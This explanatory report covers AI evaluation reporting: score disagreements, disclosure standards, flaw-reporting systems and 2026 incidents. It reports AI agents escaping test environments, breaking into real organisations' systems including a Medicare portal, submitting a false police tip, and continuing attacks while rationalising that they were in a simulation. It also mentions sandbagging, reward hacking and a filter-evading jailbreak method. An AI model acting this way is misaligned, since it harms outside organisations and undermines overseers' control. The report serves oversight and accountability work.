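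A disagreement can even arise after the model has finished. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, with lower values being better, and researchers use it to check how much quality a model loses when they compress it. They add up the model's prediction error, or loss, *L* over the text, divide by the text's length and take the exponential. But some programs count length in tokens and others in words:

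*token perplexity = e^(L / number of tokens)*

*word perplexity = e^(L / number of words)*

| Model | Token perplexity | Word perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |

Batzner and colleagues calculated both figures in each row from the same total loss. The gap is wider for Llama because it splits the text into about 28% more tokens than there are words, compared with about 5% more for OPT. No single conversion factor therefore works for both. If someone compressed Llama and reported a token perplexity of 6.0, a reader who compared it with the original model's word perplexity of 8.79 would conclude that compression had improved the model, when in fact the model had become worse.

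### How often organisations disagree

Reuel and colleagues looked for disagreements of every kind in the Evaluation Cards collection. They found 181 groups in which more than one organisation had reported a score for the same model, benchmark and metric. In 94 of them, or 51.9%, the scores diverged by more than the 5% threshold, meaning that

*(highest score − lowest score) / (top of scale − bottom of scale) > 0.05*

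Reported scores for the same model on the same benchmark can differ by more than 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. For GPT-5 on MATH-500, they ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

The paper also gives a much lower figure, 7.2%, for the roughly 900 pairings of model and benchmark that more than one party reported. The two figures are compatible because the 181 groups cover at most a fifth of those pairings. In the rest, the parties apparently did not report scores on the same metric. The 51.9% is the better estimate of how often comparable scores diverge, but it is based on few cases.

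The site can't show how much of the divergence comes from chance, because its threshold for flagging a gap ignores the size of the test. On a benchmark of 30 questions, two runs that differ by two correct answers are 6.7 points apart. On one with 10,000 questions, a 4-point gap almost certainly isn't due to chance, but the site doesn't flag it. A fixed threshold also works poorly for safety tests. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests lets through five times as many as one that refuses 99%, but their scores differ by only 4 points.

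Some of the disagreements may not be real. For Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, the collection lists 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact. Llama 3.2 is a family of models with 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two organisations may have tested different models. When Reuel and colleagues checked samples of their automatic name-matching, it was right for 98.3% of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks and 86.7% of metrics. Matching errors can create or hide disagreements. The 51.9% figure also may not apply to the great majority of results, which only one party has reported, because organisations choose which models and benchmarks to test.

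### What to do with two conflicting scores

Someone who finds two published scores for one model on one benchmark can work through the following steps, which begin with the cheapest.

1. **Check whether the conflict matters.** If both scores fall on the same side of the threshold that the decision depends on, record both and go no further.
2. **Make sure they measure the same thing.** Compare the exact model, the version and part of the benchmark, the metric and the way the tester calculated it. If any of these differ, the scores may both be right.
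3. **Compare the setups.** Look at the harness, prompt, temperature, answer limit, budget, number of attempts and hosting service. Where they differ, prefer the score whose setup is closest to the situation the decision is about. Where a setting is missing, ask the tester.
4. **Compare the gap with chance.** With individual answers, match the questions by their text and use the paired formula, with clustered errors for related questions. With totals alone, use the unpaired formula. If both testers used the same questions, it overstates the uncertainty, so a gap of more than about two standard errors probably has a cause other than chance. A smaller gap is inconclusive.
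5. **Read the answers that scored differently.** Look for empty or shortened answers and grading mistakes, as well as reward hacking or weak elicitation.
6. **Rerun part of the test.** Change one setting at a time, on enough questions to detect a gap of the size in dispute.
7. **If the gap remains unexplained, publish both scores.** A safety decision that can't wait should rest on the more worrying one, unless the earlier steps have shown it to be a mistake.

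## What an evaluation report should disclose and what it may withhold

To resolve a conflict between two scores, readers need details that only the testers have, such as the budget, the prompts and the individual answers. The testers choose which of these to publish, and they have good reasons to withhold some, for example to avoid helping attackers.

### From a percentage to a report

If an institute announced only that a new model gave forbidden help in 25% of its tests, nobody could act on that. ISED's guidance for evaluators describes what the institute should add.

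The report should open with the purpose of the test and the kind of user it represents. Here the institute wanted to know whether a skilled attacker could get help breaking into computer networks, so readers can infer little from the result about what ordinary users will experience. The report should then describe the method. The institute tried 120 requests that the model should refuse, and readers need to know who wrote them, when, and in which languages. They also need to know who judged the answers. If a language model judged them, the report should include its instructions and state how many of its judgements people checked.

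The institute should specify the exact version of the model, its settings and any standing instructions it received. It should give a confidence interval, which runs from 18% to 33% for 30 failures in 120 requests, and explain where the result may not apply. It should also disclose its relationship with the developer.

OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators covers many of the same points but asks for more detail about the test itself. OpenAI says a report should give the budget in turns, tokens, retries, time and money, and explain how the testers looked for reward hacking, contamination, refusals and sandbagging, and what they did to the score when they found any. ISED asks for any settings that could affect the result but doesn't name the harness or the budget. It refers readers to separate guidance from Singapore on complex systems.

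OpenAI's list leaves out statistical uncertainty and the evaluator's ties to the developer. The second omission matters more, because an evaluator could follow the whole list without revealing that OpenAI had provided free use of its models or approved the report's text.

### Three claims and their setups

OpenAI also wants each report to state what kind of claim the test supports, because each kind needs a different setup.

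| Claim | Setup | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a task | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user would have | Why the setup is a fair stand-in for such a user; tokens, cost and time |
| One model does better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared harness or a fixed set chosen beforehand | The shared setup and its known limitations |
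| A safeguard holds | The strongest credible attack by a defined kind of attacker | The safeguards in place, the attack, and the effort allowed |

The institute's 25% result for the safeguards depends on the attack used to test them. If the institute allowed one specialist ten days, a larger team might have bypassed the safeguards more often.

The figure is a poor measure of capability because the model refused most of the requests. A capability test would need a version of the model that doesn't refuse and a harness suited to long tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better in simulated networks when its harness used compaction, which preserves relevant information as a session gets longer.

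The figure also can't show that the model is less safe than a competing model, because an attack developed on one model may work less well on another.

OpenAI hopes its recommendations will inform national and international standards, which would then apply to its own models. Calling for strong elicitation goes against its interest in releasing those models, because strong elicitation tends to raise scores on dangerous capabilities, which makes a release harder to justify. But OpenAI also suggests using Codex, its own harness, as a shared setup for comparing coding agents. Codex's command-line version is open source, so competitors can inspect it, but models trained to work in Codex may still have an advantage there. OpenAI cites CORE-Bench, a benchmark on which switching to Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, changed both performance and cost. Running every model in both harnesses would show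 how much the ranking depends on the harness.

### A checklist with marks

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turns advice of this kind into a standard that readers can use to grade reports on benchmarks of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, the construction and grading of the test, elicitation, the model's performance, a baseline for comparison, and the interpretation of the results. Some criteria are alternatives. For example, a report on a test with human graders has to describe the graders, while a report on an automatically graded test has to name the grading model. The researchers revised the standard after comments from 23 experts, including some at AI companies. Version 1, from August 2025, still seems to be current.

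Each criterion has a minimum and a fuller requirement. A report gets one point for meeting both, half a point for meeting only the minimum, and nothing otherwise. On the uncertainty criterion, a report that gives a score as "62%" gets nothing, one that gives "62% (95% confidence interval 55–69%)" gets half a point, and one that also states that the figure comes from ten runs gets the full point. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion that applies.

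Information in another document doesn't count, even if it is public, because a reader should be able to find the evidence in one place. The marks measure only how completely a test is reported, so a developer who fully described a badly designed test would get a perfect score. Experts could then see from the description that the test was bad.

The criteria on interpretation include disclosures that neither ISED nor OpenAI requests. A developer should explain which results would have led it to the opposite conclusion and whether it committed to that interpretation before the test. In one of the standard's example answers, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would rule out expert skill at fixing failed experiments. A higher score would be weak evidence of the skill and lead to more tests. The developer should also predict how the model's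 performance may improve over the next three to six months, state how long its staff had to consider the results before release, and describe any serious disagreement among them.

| What the report gives | ISED | OpenAI's playbook | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, method and model version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harness and budget | In general terms | Yes | Yes |
| Statistical uncertainty | Yes | No | Yes |
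| Signs of reward hacking or evaluation awareness | No | Yes | No |
| A score to compare with | Other models' scores | No | Human experts' scores, or a reason for leaving them out |
| The evaluator's ties to the developer | Yes | No | No |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | No | No | Yes |

An evaluator would therefore do best to combine the three. STREAM is written for benchmarks and warns that it isn't sufficient for red-teaming or uplift studies. For uplift studies, it suggests borrowing from the reporting rules for clinical trials. NIST's November draft may eventually fill that gap.

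### What system cards contained

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, graded the system cards of three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one card partly or fully met each of 16 of the 23 criteria, but no single card came close to meeting all 16. OpenAI's card met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risks. For its best-documented test, Anthropic's card met 11 of 23 criteria, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

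The companies often left out different things. All three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to find the fault in a laboratory procedure. Only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its results, and only the other two gave human experts' scores.

These omissions affected what a reader would conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. This comparison was imperfect, because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model had.

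The version of the test also mattered for o3. OpenAI asked models to choose the single correct answer to each virology question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. The test's makers later recommended asking for every correct answer, which is harder. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have been saturated, so a reader of the system card would have missed a substantial improvement in a dangerous skill.

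None of the cards met the other seven criteria. None gave sample questions, fully described elicitation or stated concretely which results would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, reported a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons without an example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall or planning.

Reed and colleagues had all helped write STREAM, and they were grading model cards published before it existed. They sent their grades to the companies for comment. They deliberately chose cards that were among the most detailed at the time, so a typical card would probably have scored lower.

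It is hard to tell whether reporting has improved since then. Reed and colleagues had the impression that cards were becoming more detailed, but didn't measure it. The study of 186 developers' reports described earlier found a steep decline in reporting on environmental costs. Both may be right, because companies' release policies depend on tests for dangerous capabilities and not on electricity use. OpenAI has since set a good example by publishing GPT-5.5's near-perfect scores on Apollo Research's sandbagging tests together with the signs that the model suspected a test, rather than the scores alone.

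Readers still learn little about the conditions of outside tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that the contracts for these tests are individually negotiated and rarely public, and that public information seldom shows whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding.

An official American template would not necessarily change this. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) drafted one for NIST, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*. NIST took comments until 16 September and plans to submit a later version to the international standards bodies. The draft has optional fields for an outside evaluator's identity, scope and level of access, and for confidence intervals. In the default version for models, the evaluation section is only "recommended". A developer could therefore leave out every test result and still truthfully claim to follow the template, though it would have to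 include a licence if it offered the model to outsiders under specific terms. The template is flexible because it is meant for models of every kind, many of them harmless. Anyone can write a stricter profile for a particular use, and one for the most capable models could make these fields compulsory.

### One finding for three readers

Publishing everything would be a mistake too. ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and oversight organisations, and the developer. The institute with the 25% result could write a different account for each. The public version might read:

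> In a ten-day test in October, specialists bypassed Model A's safeguards against helping with hacking. Using one reusable method, they obtained forbidden help with 30 of 120 requests (25%, 95% confidence interval 18–33%). Without the method, they succeeded with 2 of the same 120. The institute has given the method to the developer and is withholding it from the public. The developer provided free access to the model but had no control over this text.

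A customer deciding whether to use the model would learn how serious the weakness is, and a reader would know that something is missing and why. An attacker would learn only that a method exists. A government body needs to know whether other models are at risk and how soon attackers might find the method, so its version would add:

> The method hides a request's purpose from the filter that screens users' messages. One specialist developed it in about 60 hours, and applying it now takes minutes. Most of the successful requests were about finding weaknesses in web servers. The institute has not tried the method on other companies' models.

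ISED would also allow the institute to send the method itself to a government institute over a secure channel, so officials could try it on other companies' models. The developer has to reproduce and repair the failure, so it should get the exact prompts, the harness code, the settings and the transcripts of all 240 attempts.

A company's directors are hard to place in ISED's scheme because they belong to the developer but have little use for transcripts. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that boards, executives and in some cases regulators get the full report, and that outsiders get a summary or a redacted version. If the board didn't get the report, a safety team could fix the faulty filter without the directors learning that it had failed.

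All three accounts should contain the same score and conclusion. If the institute wrote in the public version that the safeguards "performed well overall" but listed 30 failures in the developer's version, it would be misleading the public.

### Reasons to withhold

The clearest reason to withhold test material is that it could be misused. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon may contain correct instructions for building one. ISED recommends that evaluators share such material only with carefully vetted people who need it. They should tell everyone else how they made and checked the questions, and perhaps include invented examples.

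Developers may also withhold details of elicitation because they are commercially valuable or could help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues don't mark a report down for this if the developer shares the details with an independent body, such as a government institute, and the report includes that body's statement about them. Readers then have to trust the independent body, so its statement should be specific. For example, "we read all the prompts and found no obvious way to improve them" is much more useful than "we reviewed the elicitation".

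Evaluators may withhold even harmless questions to prevent contamination, which happens when a model trains on the test. If they publish a test, they can put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in every file so that developers can find those files in their training data and remove them. A model that can recite the string has probably trained on the test or on something that quoted it. A model that can't may still have trained on the questions, because people often copy them to other websites without the string.

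ISED therefore wants evaluators to keep some questions unpublished. A large gap between a model's scores on the published and held-out questions suggests contamination, provided the evaluator divided the questions at random. Suppose a model scores 84% on 400 published questions and 71% on 100 held-out ones. The standard error of the difference is

*√( 0.84 × 0.16/400 + 0.71 × 0.29/100 ) ≈ 0.049*

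so the 13-point gap is about 2.7 standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance. With only 25 held-out questions, the same gap would be 1.4 standard errors, which is inconclusive.

Comparing a model's scores on published and withheld questions may not reveal that its developer trained it for the test. The developer can use the published questions to generate thousands of similar ones and train on those, which would raise the model's scores on both sets. ISED therefore thinks evaluators must withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce the risk substantially, though evaluators still disagree about how much. Withholding more of the test leaves outsiders less able to check for wrong answers and vague instructions, which turned out to be common even in a public benchmark that OpenAI had paid experts to review.

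ISED thinks impartial third parties are well suited to keeping the held-out questions. In NIST's programme for testing models on unpublished data, outside organisations supply original datasets with a meaningful task for each, and developers submit their models (Defense One, 2026). Developers then have no control over the questions, and reviewers could still check the questions for errors without publishing them.

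### When secrecy hides weak work

A company can cite security to avoid embarrassment, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the security concern is real. But many of the details that reveal a weak test are harmless to publish. An attacker gains nothing from knowing how many questions a test had, what qualifications the question writers had, how often two graders agreed or how many times the model refused. Anthropic disclosed that its private test on biological weapons had 33 questions, which is enough for a reader to calculate that a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 17 points either way.

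Publishing a single sample question adds little risk of contamination, and its author can redact details such as the name of a pathogen. Reed and colleagues point out that OpenAI published redacted examples of this kind in 2024. When a report leaves out even harmless details, readers have reason to suspect that the test was poor, or at least that the report was carelessly written.

Lack of time is a more sympathetic excuse, since developers often write system cards in a hurry before a release. McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit the extra work by providing a three-page template and setting criteria that, in many cases, take only a few sentences to satisfy. A careful tester will already have most of the information.

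### What the law requires

Most of this guidance is voluntary, but European and Californian law makes some disclosure compulsory.

The EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission's power to fine them began in August 2026. Companies that sign the Code of Practice promise to send the AI Office a Model Report before putting such a model on the market. The report has to justify the release, describe the evaluations, and include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Signatories have to publish only a summary, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A company that doesn't sign the Code can show in another way that it complies with the Act.

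California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and puts more emphasis on publication. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When they release a new model of that size, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

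New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The future of both state laws is uncertain because a December 2025 presidential order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI regulation. Companies can also use a voluntary reporting framework from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. IT-Online reported that the framework's second version is simpler and is meant to attract smaller firms.

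SB 53 requires a summary but doesn't specify how detailed it must be. A developer could publish a paragraph stating that it had tested for biological risks, that an outside evaluator had helped and that the risk was acceptable. That might satisfy the law, but it would earn almost no marks under STREAM. The European reports should contain much better evidence, but only the AI Office will be able to judge it.

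## Reporting flaws and incidents, and what happens next

A confidential report to a regulator doesn't warn other developers, whose models may have the same fault. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI publicly disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face. This disclosure led Anthropic and OpenAI to find at least four other incidents. On 23 July, Anthropic began searching its own test records, and by the next day it had found three cases of Claude models breaking into real organisations' systems. The two organisations it had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). OpenAI searched its older records and found that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website.

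### Why one developer's flaw matters to the rest

Flaws often turn up in more than one system. Longpre and Appel call these flaws "transferable" in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. A company that builds a product on someone else's model inherits that model's flaws, and separate developers tend to train their models on similar data with similar methods. A researcher who tells only one developer may therefore leave several others exposed.

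Software security has long had customs for reporting flaws. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told a workshop in October 2024 that people who test ordinary software know whom to inform and when, but that he had no such procedure for AI. A fault in a model that many companies rent through an online service affects all of them as well as the developer. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) also reports a warning from Rumman Chowdhury of the non-profit Humane Intelligence that AI systems are probabilistic, which makes it hard to identify how a harm comes about and therefore to prevent it.

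### An invented flaw, from discovery to repair

In March 2025, Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors proposed a system for reporting AI flaws, with a standard report, legal protection for good-faith research, bounties, and a centre to route the reports. Suppose a pharmacist notices that Model A sometimes recommends an adult dose of paracetamol when a parent asks in Swahili about a feverish child.

The pharmacist wants to measure the problem with a script, but the developer's terms of service forbid automatic data collection. Under the proposed safe harbour, the developer promises not to take legal action unless there is evidence that a researcher broke its published rules for testing. She needs this promise more than a hacker would. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council told the 2024 workshop that existing law covers security testing, and that it should explicitly cover research into other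 harms, such as bias and dangerous outputs.

She runs 200 questions and gets a dangerous dose in 18 answers. The standard report asks for the system, the times of the tests, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, the company policy it violates, and tags that help the developer set priorities. For flaws in a model's output, Longpre and Appel recommend adding how often the flaw appears, which here is 9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 14%. This figure matters because a developer who tried one of her questions three times would have about a 75% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

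The pharmacist then tries the questions on Model B, from another company, and gets 16 dangerous answers. She sends a single report to the proposed Disclosure Coordination Center, which forwards it to both developers, the services that host the models, a medicines regulator, and a clinic whose app uses Model A. The pharmacist had never heard of the app and couldn't have been expected to, because companies often build models into products without telling the public.

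The centre also sets a date for publication, say in 60 days. The first developer adds a dosage check within three weeks. The second asks for two extra months to retrain its model. The centre gives it two extra weeks, since the first developer's check shows a quicker repair works. If the first developer had announced its repair immediately, people would have known what to try on Model B.

That delay makes more sense for a jailbreak than for the dosage error, which nobody would gain by exploiting. An early warning would help parents, so a sensible centre would publish at least a general notice at once.

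The pharmacist might get no money, because many companies pay bounties only for security flaws. Longpre and Appel want them to pay for safety flaws too. They also want companies to replace the usual email address with a form that lets people report anonymously and track the fix.

The proposal leaves some problems unsolved. A centre without legal powers could pass on a report but not force anyone to act on it. It would also hold a list of unrepaired flaws in widely used models, which attackers would want to steal.

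Parts of the system now exist. In 2025 the companies in the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats with one another. That year, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of their safeguards against biological weapons. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published a model safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. But no organisation appears to do everything the proposed centre would do. The Forum's agreement doesn't help the clinic in the example, because the clinic isn't a member.

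### When the evaluation causes the incident

In 2026 several incidents came from developers' own testing and training. In three of them, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an environment built by an outside partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. Claude attacked real organisations, and in the most damaging case it reached a database and obtained several hundred rows of real data. A later search found a fourth case.

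In the Australian case, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

The Philadelphia case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had set to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was a police appeal about an unsolved murder, and the model submitted a made-up tip. The website marked the tip as spam, so no investigator received it.

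| Incident | Event | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three break-ins by Claude models | April at the earliest | 24 July | 27 July, with one organisation not yet reached | 30 July |
| Fourth break-in by a Claude model | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by the Australian government |
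| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

The Medicare dates are in Australian time. Most come from documents tabled in parliament, which *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) sets out. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's announcement. For the police tip, the discovery date comes from *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (Novaknown, 2026), and the date of notice comes from *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (CBS News).

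OpenAI has published other cases. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions six in September, and another Fortune report counted 19 by mid-October, most of them from May or June. Government testers can cause incidents too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. The model was deliberately given internet access for that test.

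### Where the time went

Police heard about the false tip 81 days after the model sent it. Anthropic didn't discover it for the first 72 of those days, so reporting it immediately after discovery would have shortened the delay by only nine days. Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, which addresses the delay in detection.

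OpenAI was slower to pass on what it knew. It had recorded the Medicare breach internally by 12 August but did not write to the agency responsible, Services Australia, for another 29 days. It then emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They saw the email nearly 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the agency first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, although OpenAI had offered a briefing in its first message. A coordination centre with a known contact at each agency might have cut about a week from the delay after the email, but it couldn't have shortened the 29 days before it.

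Anthropic published quickly in July, but withdrew its explanation on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It had described the three break-ins as closer to operational failures than to a fault in the models' alignment, largely because Claude had written in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation. But when Anthropic's researchers replayed parts of one run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks that Claude interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task.

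The July search was also incomplete. It covered about 141,000 runs but missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found the fourth break-in while preparing those transcripts for METR, which has agreed to investigate all four cases. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. This is reassuring about the number of such incidents, but the search relied on an automated first pass to flag 9.2 million transcripts and on Claude itself to review them.

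Both mistakes in July made the situation look better than it was. Anthropic could have avoided the first by publishing what the models did and explaining the cause later. The second is harder to avoid, though a company can at least state which records it has not searched.

### What companies have to report

The rules in Europe and the American states mostly require companies to report incidents to a government body, and the deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of one.

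| Rule | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services, or in urgent cases an authority able to respond |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | State authorities |

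By these standards, Anthropic was reasonably prompt once it knew. It told those affected within three days in July and nine days in October. OpenAI took 29 days, which would have missed every deadline in the table.

The comparison is only a benchmark, though, because the duties may not have applied to these incidents. SB 53 covers thefts of model weights and losses of control that cause death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their own developer in ways that make catastrophe materially more likely. A false tip that landed in a spam folder fits none of these categories, and the Medicare breach probably doesn't either. A break-in by an unreleased agent on another continent is also doubtful as a serious incident under the European rules.

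None of the three rules requires a company to notify an organisation that its model broke into. Data-protection law may require this if personal data leak, but that leaves out cases like the Medicare portal, where the agent apparently reached only program files and statistics. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives companies no reason to look for incidents sooner, since a company that never reads its transcripts would never miss it. Such deadlines should therefore come with a duty to monitor tests while they run.

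Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. Such an alert could prompt other companies to search their records, as OpenAI's disclosure did in July. But The Next Web reported that the Call sets no deadlines, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

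Australia may add its own rules. The OpenAI breach prompted the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which considered reporting obligations. According to Information Age, the breach has also strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

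Reporting a flaw is useful only if someone repairs it, and there is little public evidence of repairs. The most direct attempt to count them is *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026 by the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. It covers 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. These reports contained 1,120 separate findings.

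The researchers narrowed these to 211 adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under the companies' own safety policies. Of these, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a public response by the company to each one. A response counted only if it was a specific and proportionate step, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly credited the finding.

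The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. They documented some influence on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but binding government action in only one case.

The 86% is the share of findings that companies didn't publicly acknowledge, which may differ from the share they left unfixed. A company that quietly fixed a flaw, or announced the fix without saying who had found the flaw, counts as not having responded. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 findings counted as having no response, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%. They have reasons to keep quiet, since crediting a finding means admitting that the model was unsafe, and describing the fix in detail may help attackers. Some findings were also only a few months old when the study appeared, and a developer can't change copies of a model that people have already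 downloaded.

The figure could also be too generous, because an announced safeguard may not work. Outsiders usually can't tell whether it does, and the study supports this finding more firmly than it supports the figure. The pharmacist in the invented example would be in the same position if Model A's developer thanked her and said nothing more. She could rerun her 200 questions, but a tester who had used a special pre-release version of a model couldn't repeat the test.

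The Belfer Center compares AI with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, repairing faults, verifying the repairs and following up. A coordination centre could do part of this without revealing secrets by publishing, for each report, whether the developer had answered, whether it had made a change, and whether someone independent had retested the model.

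### How long to wait before publishing

OpenAI said it waited to contact Australian agencies because it wanted to finish its investigation and give them a detailed account. It later conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, and apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The weakness was in the agency's own server, so only the agency could repair it, and it was still there when staff checked in mid-September. If an attacker had a 1% chance each day of finding the same weakness, the chance of finding it within 29 days would have been about 25%. The usual argument for delay is that publishing a weakness helps attackers until someone repairs it, which is as good a reason to tell the owner at once as it is to keep the weakness from the public.

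Developers generally want time to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, as OpenAI's terms for embedded evaluators show. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions, however, allow a delay only for redactions. Longpre and Appel would let the coordination centre decide how long any delay should last.

When a report would reveal a working attack on many models, delaying publication until the flaw is fixed protects people only for a limited time. In ordinary software security, Google's Project Zero team usually gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If attackers had a 1% chance each day of finding the flaw themselves, they would have about a 60% chance of finding it within those 90 days, so an open-ended extension would soon offer little protection. A report like the one on the false police tip gives attackers nothing to use, so it needs no delay.

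Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on outside servers, submitted forms it shouldn't have, or worked around limits on what it could reach. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, some of them American government agencies, because they had asked it to and because it wanted to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It had notified each agency and briefed the White House. The public learned where a murder tip had gone because the Philadelphia police disclosed it.

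Withholding an organisation's name makes sense while a weakness is open, and it probably makes organisations more willing to cooperate. Once the owner has repaired the weakness, the security reason mostly disappears, leaving the public body's wish to avoid embarrassment. People who rely on that body's website have a stronger claim to know, so a notice that withholds a name should also give a date for revisiting the decision.

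## Tracking progress and reporting what has not been tested

The public record of AI safety consists of the tests people ran and the incidents they noticed, so it contains little about harms that nobody has tested for. Researchers look for these gaps with a gap map, a grid with a cell for every combination of harm and kind of test. An empty cell means that nobody has tested for that harm in that way.

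### How to make a gap map

Weidinger and colleagues made one in 2023 to accompany their three-layer scheme. They listed harms in six areas: representation and toxicity, misinformation, leaks of private or hazardous information, malicious use, human autonomy, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. They then collected every test they knew of that someone had run on a generative model, leaving out tests that might have suited such a model but that nobody had tried on one. They labelled each test by harm area, layer and type of output (text, images, audio, video or a combination), which made 90 cells.

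Three-quarters of the tests examined text, four examined audio and none examined video. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) reports that 85.6% covered the capability layer, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. All 18 video cells were empty. If each test belongs in one cell, the four audio tests filled at most four of the 18 audio cells, so at least 32 of the 90 cells were empty.

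The researchers suspected that text attracted more research because text models spread first. They didn't think sound and video were less likely than text to cause harm. For example, a voice model trained mostly on a few accents may speak others badly, but the researchers found no test that measured this in generative systems.

The 2023 map depended on what its authors and reviewers knew about. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) instead used a systematic search of English-language publications, which found more than 200 tests. As in the 2023 map, four tests covered audio and none covered video. Malicious use was added to the list of neglected harms, and leaks of private or hazardous information were no longer on it. The two maps' cut-off dates were only about two months apart, so these changes probably came from the new search and labels,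 not from new tests.

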